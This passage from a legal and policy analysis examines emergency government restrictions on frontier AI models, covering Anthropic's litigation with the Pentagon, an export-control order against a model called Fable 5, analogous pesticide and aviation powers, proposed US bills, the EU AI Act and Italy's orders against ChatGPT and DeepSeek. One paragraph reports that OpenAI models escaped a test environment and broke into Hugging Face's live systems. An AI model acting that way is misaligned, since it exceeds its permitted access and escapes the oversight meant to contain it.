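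Judge Lin rejected the government's argument that following section 3252 was enough. The section's lack of advance notice makes sense for foreign saboteurs, who generally have no due-process rights, but she held that an American company with a large federal business was owed more. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier that month about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of military companies. Without a specific need for urgency, officials must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply. Winning on that ground can still bring little relief, since the appeals court sent Hesai's case back to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing.

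The judgment also covers announcements made outside formal channels. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but argued that his social-media post was not a decision courts could review. Judge Lin disagreed because the post was unqualified and told companies to comply immediately. A cabinet member who publicly ordered a developer to withdraw a model could expect the same ruling, unless Congress had limited court review, as it has for export controls.

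### The appeals ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the military's needs during an active conflict with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The comparison would be different for a frontier model on general sale, because restricting it would also harm the developer's customers.

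Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May 19 hearing, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the department could have just stopped buying from the company. Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog, also contrasts the immediate halt with an ordinary wind-down through procurement channels. Anthropic had pointed out earlier that the Pentagon was calling the company a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That is awkward for the government but not decisive, since removing software that troops are using may be more dangerous than leaving it in place for a while.

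On September 25, 2026, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* upheld the department's exclusion of the company. They dismissed the due-process claim because the department had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then given it a fair opportunity to object. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) summarises the decision as holding that an immediate blacklisting on urgent national-security grounds was lawful. On this view, prompt notice after the order can be enough.

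The Pentagon's review was less prompt than its notice. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, 91 days after the notice. The department that had imposed the exclusion also conducted the review. If Commerce had taken as long over Fable 5, it would have answered in September.

The two courts were partly answering different questions, since they applied different statutes to different official actions. They also saw different risks. Judge Lin concentrated on remote interference, which Anthropic could disprove. The appeals judges emphasised the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a current military operation. An earlier hearing on the trained restrictions would have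 changed less, because Anthropic admitted to them. Under *Mathews*, the value of a hearing depends on whether the company can tell officials something that might change their minds.

The appeals ruling is a weaker precedent for a recall like the one in June than it first appears. It concerned the Pentagon's own purchasing, and even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. In the June recall, Commerce restricted what Anthropic could sell to everyone else.

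On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems under section 4713, while the California judgment goes against the wider bans.

### The customer that sued over Fable 5

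Anthropic did not challenge the June letter in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did on June 23, eleven days after the order. The order directly covered the legal-software firm's developers in Canada, who are Canadian. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers in emergencies. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and block its enforcement in the meantime.

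Legion told the court that it could never regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension, because AI was advancing so fast. The argument is reasonable, though Legion's American competitors had lost the same model on the same evening. Legion's disadvantage would have been much clearer if Anthropic had restored access only to Americans.

The export-control exemption would have been a serious obstacle to the APA claim, because it covers court review as well as notice. The argument that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute was more promising. Under an earlier export law that also restricted review, the D.C. Circuit held in *Dart v. United States* (1988) that judges could still stop officials from plainly exceeding their powers. Legion could have pointed to the gaps lawyers had identified in the order's legal basis, especially the doubt about whether remote use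 of a model is an export.

The court had almost no time to consider Legion's claims. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, when the government still had most of the 60 days federal rules give it to answer a complaint. Legion regained access without a ruling, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the claims since.

### Why an 18-day order may never be judged

Federal courts decide only live disputes. Legion had asked the judge to cancel an order and stop officials enforcing it, and after June 30 there was nothing left to cancel or stop. A claim for damages could have kept the case alive, but the APA does not provide for them. The government also rarely has to compensate a firm when an order to the firm's supplier ruins a contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company after the government requisitioned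 all the steel plate made by the mill that was due to supply it.

Two exceptions might have helped. A court can hear a case about a restriction that has already ended if such restrictions are always too short to litigate and the same party is likely to face another. The Supreme Court used this exception in *SEC v. Sloan*, the case about back-to-back trading suspensions. A government also usually can't end a case by stopping the challenged conduct, unless it shows that the conduct will not recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and said they would not put him back on it based on current information. The Court unanimously let his case continue because this assurance did not rule out listing him again for similar conduct.

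In his withdrawal letter, Lutnick promised even less, keeping the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed. So a court could have found the dispute still live, most easily if Anthropic had sued. But a developer that has just negotiated its model's return has little reason to sue the department that could restrict it again. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said during the dispute that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". A customer whose access has been restored also has little reason to sue, because a ruling would mainly benefit other people.

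Even a fast court ruling would probably come too late. Judge Lin issued her first injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a national-security case. At that pace, Legion would have had a decision on July 10, ten days after the controls ended. If Anthropic had sued on Monday, June 15, the first working day after the order, the decision would have come on July 2, still two days after they ended. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but many would hesitate to block a new security order before seeing the government's evidence.

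As a result, nobody has settled whether Commerce had the power it used, and the department can send more letters of this kind while their legality is still in doubt.

### Emergency orders for pesticides and aircraft

Regulators of dangerous products have had emergency powers for decades, and Congress has attached deadlines to some of those powers. The pesticide and pilot rules below differ from the two powers used against Anthropic.

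| Power | Notice before the order | Review afterwards | When the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | None required | No hearing, though the company can apply for a licence | When Commerce withdraws it |
| Urgent exclusion under section 4713 | Officials can delay it | A chance to respond "as soon as practicable", and a petition to the D.C. Circuit | No fixed date |
| Emergency pesticide suspension | None required | The company has 5 days to ask for a hearing, which starts within 5 days of the request | After 90 days, unless the agency has begun cancelling the pesticide's registration |
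| Emergency order against a pilot's or airline's certificate | None required | The holder has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and a separate board rules within 5 days | At once if the board finds no emergency; otherwise the board must decide the full appeal within 60 days |

EPA can suspend a pesticide without warning if there is no time for a hearing. After the evidence is in, the hearing officer has 10 days to recommend a decision and the head of the agency 7 days to make one. With the two five-day steps, the process can take up to 27 days plus the hearing itself, which is longer than the whole June order lasted. But the manufacturer can also go straight to a federal trial court, which can suspend the order if it was arbitrary. The 90-day limit also helps by forcing the agency either to begin the ordinary process or to let the product back on sale.

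In August 2024, EPA used this power for the first time in almost 40 years when it suspended the weedkiller DCPA, which could harm unborn babies. The order took effect immediately, but the manufacturer had more than a decade's notice of the concern, because EPA had first demanded safety data from it in 2013. EPA had also publicly warned farmworkers about the chemical in April 2024.

The aviation rules are the better model for a fast-moving product because they separate whether the danger is urgent from whether the regulator is right. The FAA can revoke a certificate with immediate effect. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, then decides within days whether the case is a real emergency and has up to two months to decide the rest. Under this timetable, Anthropic would have had until June 14 to object to the June letter, and a ruling on urgency would have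 been due by June 19, four days before Legion sued and eleven days before the order ended. The five days between those deadlines would have been plenty of time to run Amazon's technique on competing models.

The board's independence matters as much as its deadline. CAISI has the expertise to review an emergency order against a model, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June letter. A reviewer outside Commerce would need staff who are cleared to see the evidence and able to test the model at short notice, and that would be hard to arrange after the order was issued.

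Aviation law sets no such time limit on grounding a whole type of aircraft. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second of two fatal crashes, though planes already in the air could finish their flights. The order had no expiry date and lasted 20 months. Few people would call that unreasonable, given 346 deaths and a flaw that took many months to fix. Still, an expiry date would have done no harm if officials could have renewed the order by showing that the planes remained unsafe.

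Neither system does much for customers. Farmers can file written arguments about an emergency pesticide suspension, but they can challenge it in court before the hearing only if the manufacturer agrees. Under the same rule, Legion would have needed Anthropic's permission to sue.

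## Notice rules in proposed US laws and in Europe

Congress has not set deadlines for AI restrictions like those it set for pesticides and pilots, but some members now want to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of them yet law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors and emergency orders. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission have a model taken off the market, under enforcement powers that began in August 2026.

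The table below compares the four. The first column follows the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, so some details may have changed. The SAFE column draws on Hashim and colleagues and on the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A dash marks a point that these accounts of SAFE and MONITOR do not cover.

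| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| On what finding | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | "Serious and immediate danger" in an emergency; unacceptable danger before release | None before release, because an unapproved model cannot launch | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
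| Notice beforehand | A warning and a chance to fix the problem, of no set length, unless there is no time | — | — | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
| Immediate effect | Yes | Presumably, in an emergency | — | Yes, in urgent cases |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | — | — | No fixed limit |
| When the company is heard | Decision within 30 days of a request for a hearing | Sponsors promise "due process" | — | As soon as possible after an urgent measure |

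### How a FRONTIER emergency order would work

The Secretary could suspend or limit a model's development, its sale, or the company's own use of it if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

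Amazon's finding in June, a few software flaws and one working exploit, probably would not have met that test. The parties would also have argued about Anthropic's defence that other models could do the same. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for publicly available information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Congress would need to settle whether a rival's chatbot counts as a public source, because that could decide many cases.

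An emergency order would go through these steps.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, for which no technical tests are necessary.
2. The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary explains why in writing and offers the chance to fix promptly afterwards.
3. The provisional order binds the developer as soon as it receives it. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with the developer, which probably includes cloud companies that resell the model.
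4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to hand over all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
5. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes first. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings of fact, which lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.

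The deadlines would work even if an official were reluctant to meet them. The Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is decided, so if the official stalls, the provisional order expires on day 45 and cannot be reissued on the same facts. If the developer asks for a hearing on the first day, the provisional order ends by day 37 at the latest, unless a final order replaces it.

The bill's review procedures would still have been too slow for the June dispute. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on June 12, the decision would have been due on July 12, twelve days after Commerce withdrew the controls. A developer can also ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, which would have been June 26 for a request made on June 12. The bill has no equivalent of the aviation board's quick ruling on whether the emergency is real. The Secretary who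 issued the order also decides the hearing or chooses the officer who conducts it.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose a product for up to 45 days because of a factual error that no court could review.

The required content of these orders clearly improves on the June letter. Each order must describe the danger, set a timeline for compliance, state what would end the restriction, and name a fix if one exists. The Secretary can also limit an order to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model. For example, an order could block new customers immediately but give hospitals two weeks to switch to another model.

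Customers would still depend on the developer for news of a provisional order. The Secretary must send Congress a copy within three days but has to publish only final orders, so there might be no official public notice for more than six weeks.

The bill extends an order to models later trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer could not distill the blocked model into a new one and release it under another name. The extension would do little about a foreign lab that copied the model through resellers, because the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people acting with them.

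### Approval before release and other American designs

The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary emergency powers almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the government's safety standards are among the delayed measures, then for about a year and a half officials could halt a model before developers knew what standards it had to meet. The sponsors released the draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and are still asking for comments, so they could add a requirement that the government publish interim criteria when the emergency powers take effect.

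Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, avoids much of the disruption of a sudden order because no customer depends on the model yet. But the developer still needs to know how long officials can take and what happens if they miss the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework with the opposite default, in which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it. If CAISI doesn't finish in time, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. If CAISI were understaffed, models could be released before their evaluations were finished, whereas an understaffed regulator under a licensing system would delay them.

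Requiring approval before launch would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, because the bypass surfaced after launch. A regulator that can license a model also needs a procedure for suspending the licence. Unless Congress wrote an exemption, the Administrative Procedure Act's protections for licence holders would apply.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Its sponsors are a Democrat and a Republican. Companies would have to build the technical means to do so in advance. This requirement would be useful whoever gives the order, because a developer that has already practised a shutdown needs less lead time.

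The same bill shows how hard it is to define an emergency in advance. Days before its introduction, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The sponsors cited the incident as a reason for the bill. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so an identical escape apparently would not trigger the new power.

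### What the EU AI Act requires before a withdrawal

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Several steps can come before a restriction. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives, and it can request access to the model to do so. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a risk. The office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make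 them binding and close the case. The June dispute ended similarly, with commitments from Anthropic, but the Act sets out this route in advance.

None of these steps has a fixed length, and the dialogue is optional. Oddly, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 attaches no such condition to a withdrawal, which is a more severe measure. A provider would probably answer that EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and that officials who have not evaluated a model can hardly know whether withdrawing it is proportionate.

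The EU's minimum notice period comes from a 2019 product safety law, the market surveillance regulation. Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of that regulation, adapted as necessary. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. Under the normal rule, a company notified on June 12, 2026 would have had until at least June 26 to reply.

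Like the American clause on urgent supply-chain exclusions, "as soon as possible" leaves the timing to officials. The rules on fines do give European companies some protection. The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear from it before fining it, and the Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed procedural rules for these cases. A provider that thought an urgent withdrawal was plainly wrong could refuse and make its case before paying anything, though it would risk a very large fine if it lost. Under the FRONTIER Act, penalties of up to $10 million a day would accrue at once and could reach $450 million over a 45-day provisional order, and wilful violators could go to prison.

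### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, has issued immediate orders against several AI chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the company hadn't told people how it used their data, lacked a legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a software bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

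OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, but the order took effect immediately. It couldn't run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked the service there the next day. Because the order concerned people in one country, OpenAI could comply by blocking users by location and keep serving everyone else. Anthropic couldn't do this under the June order, which covered foreigners everywhere.

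The Garante's president had issued the order alone under an urgency rule, and it would have lapsed unless the full board ratified it within 30 days. Officials met OpenAI by video on April 5. A week later the regulator published the conditions for lifting the order, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check at login. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet most of them and until the end of September to introduce proper age verification. It restored ChatGPT on April 28, four weeks after blocking it.

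ChatGPT's suspension in Italy lasted longer than the 18 days Fable 5 was unavailable, but OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do after less than two weeks. The staged deadlines also let the service return before the slowest fix was ready. The investigation continued long after that, and in December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. The company said it would appeal.

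*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, measures some of the disruption by comparing more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose at the same time, so part of the recovery may have come from evasion. Individual programmers seem to adjust within days, but the results are a weaker guide to the effect on companies today, because ChatGPT was only four months old and few businesses had built products around it.

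The DeepSeek case began with more notice. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, so waiting for the deadline would have achieved nothing. On January 30, with 18 days left, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data immediately, and opened an investigation.

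The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores by then, but it remained on phones that already had it. The order also did not cover DeepSeek's published weights, which anyone could still download and run without sending data to China. Because the companies denied that the regulator had any authority over them, there was little to negotiate. A quick settlement like OpenAI's depends on a company that wants to stay in the market and a regulator that tells it what it must change to do so.

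### Who should be able to stop a model

Anthropic wants Congress to create a legal process for blocking dangerous models, but its draft bill would make the government prove its case in court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the draft, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers before it leaked in October. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

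Anthropic's proposal would give developers the most warning, which the company understandably wants after June. Its critics think it would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The wait for a court ruling is also a problem. The California court took 17 days to block the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. Using the lead-time formula's illustrative figures for a serious danger, a 17-day wait would cause about 870 units of harm, compared with 100 for an immediate shutdown. Even a temporary order within days would be slow if attackers were already using the model. Congress could solve this by letting Commerce block a model for a few days while it goes to court.

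After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Opponents of licensing object to officials having a veto over every release, including harmless ones, and worry that large companies will cope with the process better than small ones. Some of them, like Adam Thierer, also object to the informal licensing they see in the White House's unpublished framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models that framework covers. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June 2 executive order rests on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

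These complaints call for different remedies. Someone who dislikes licensing itself would want officials to stop reviewing releases, but someone who mainly dislikes the secrecy might accept the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues say the act in effect formalises the administration's current approach. A published licensing system would give companies and customers more warning than the informal one does, even if it delayed more models.

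Officials who want room to act fast have a reasonable argument. Nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, so a statute with a narrow trigger may fail in the first unforeseen emergency. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in effect made this argument in July when he defended using letters instead of rules. The executive branch also continues to set its own terms. In early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That left them less than a month to choose a firm and give it access to sensitive systems.

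Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could still act quickly, issuing emergency orders without tests or warning as long as they explained themselves in writing. But these orders would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

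But whether the rule applies depends on the government's reason for acting. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models, which is not obviously the same as an imminent catastrophe. A future Secretary could cite that risk again and restrict a model by export-control letter, with no hearing and no expiry date. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk had been a substantial part of the real motive. To close this gap, Congress would have to apply the same deadlines to export-control letters about AI models, or bar the department from using such letters to withdraw a model from general sale.
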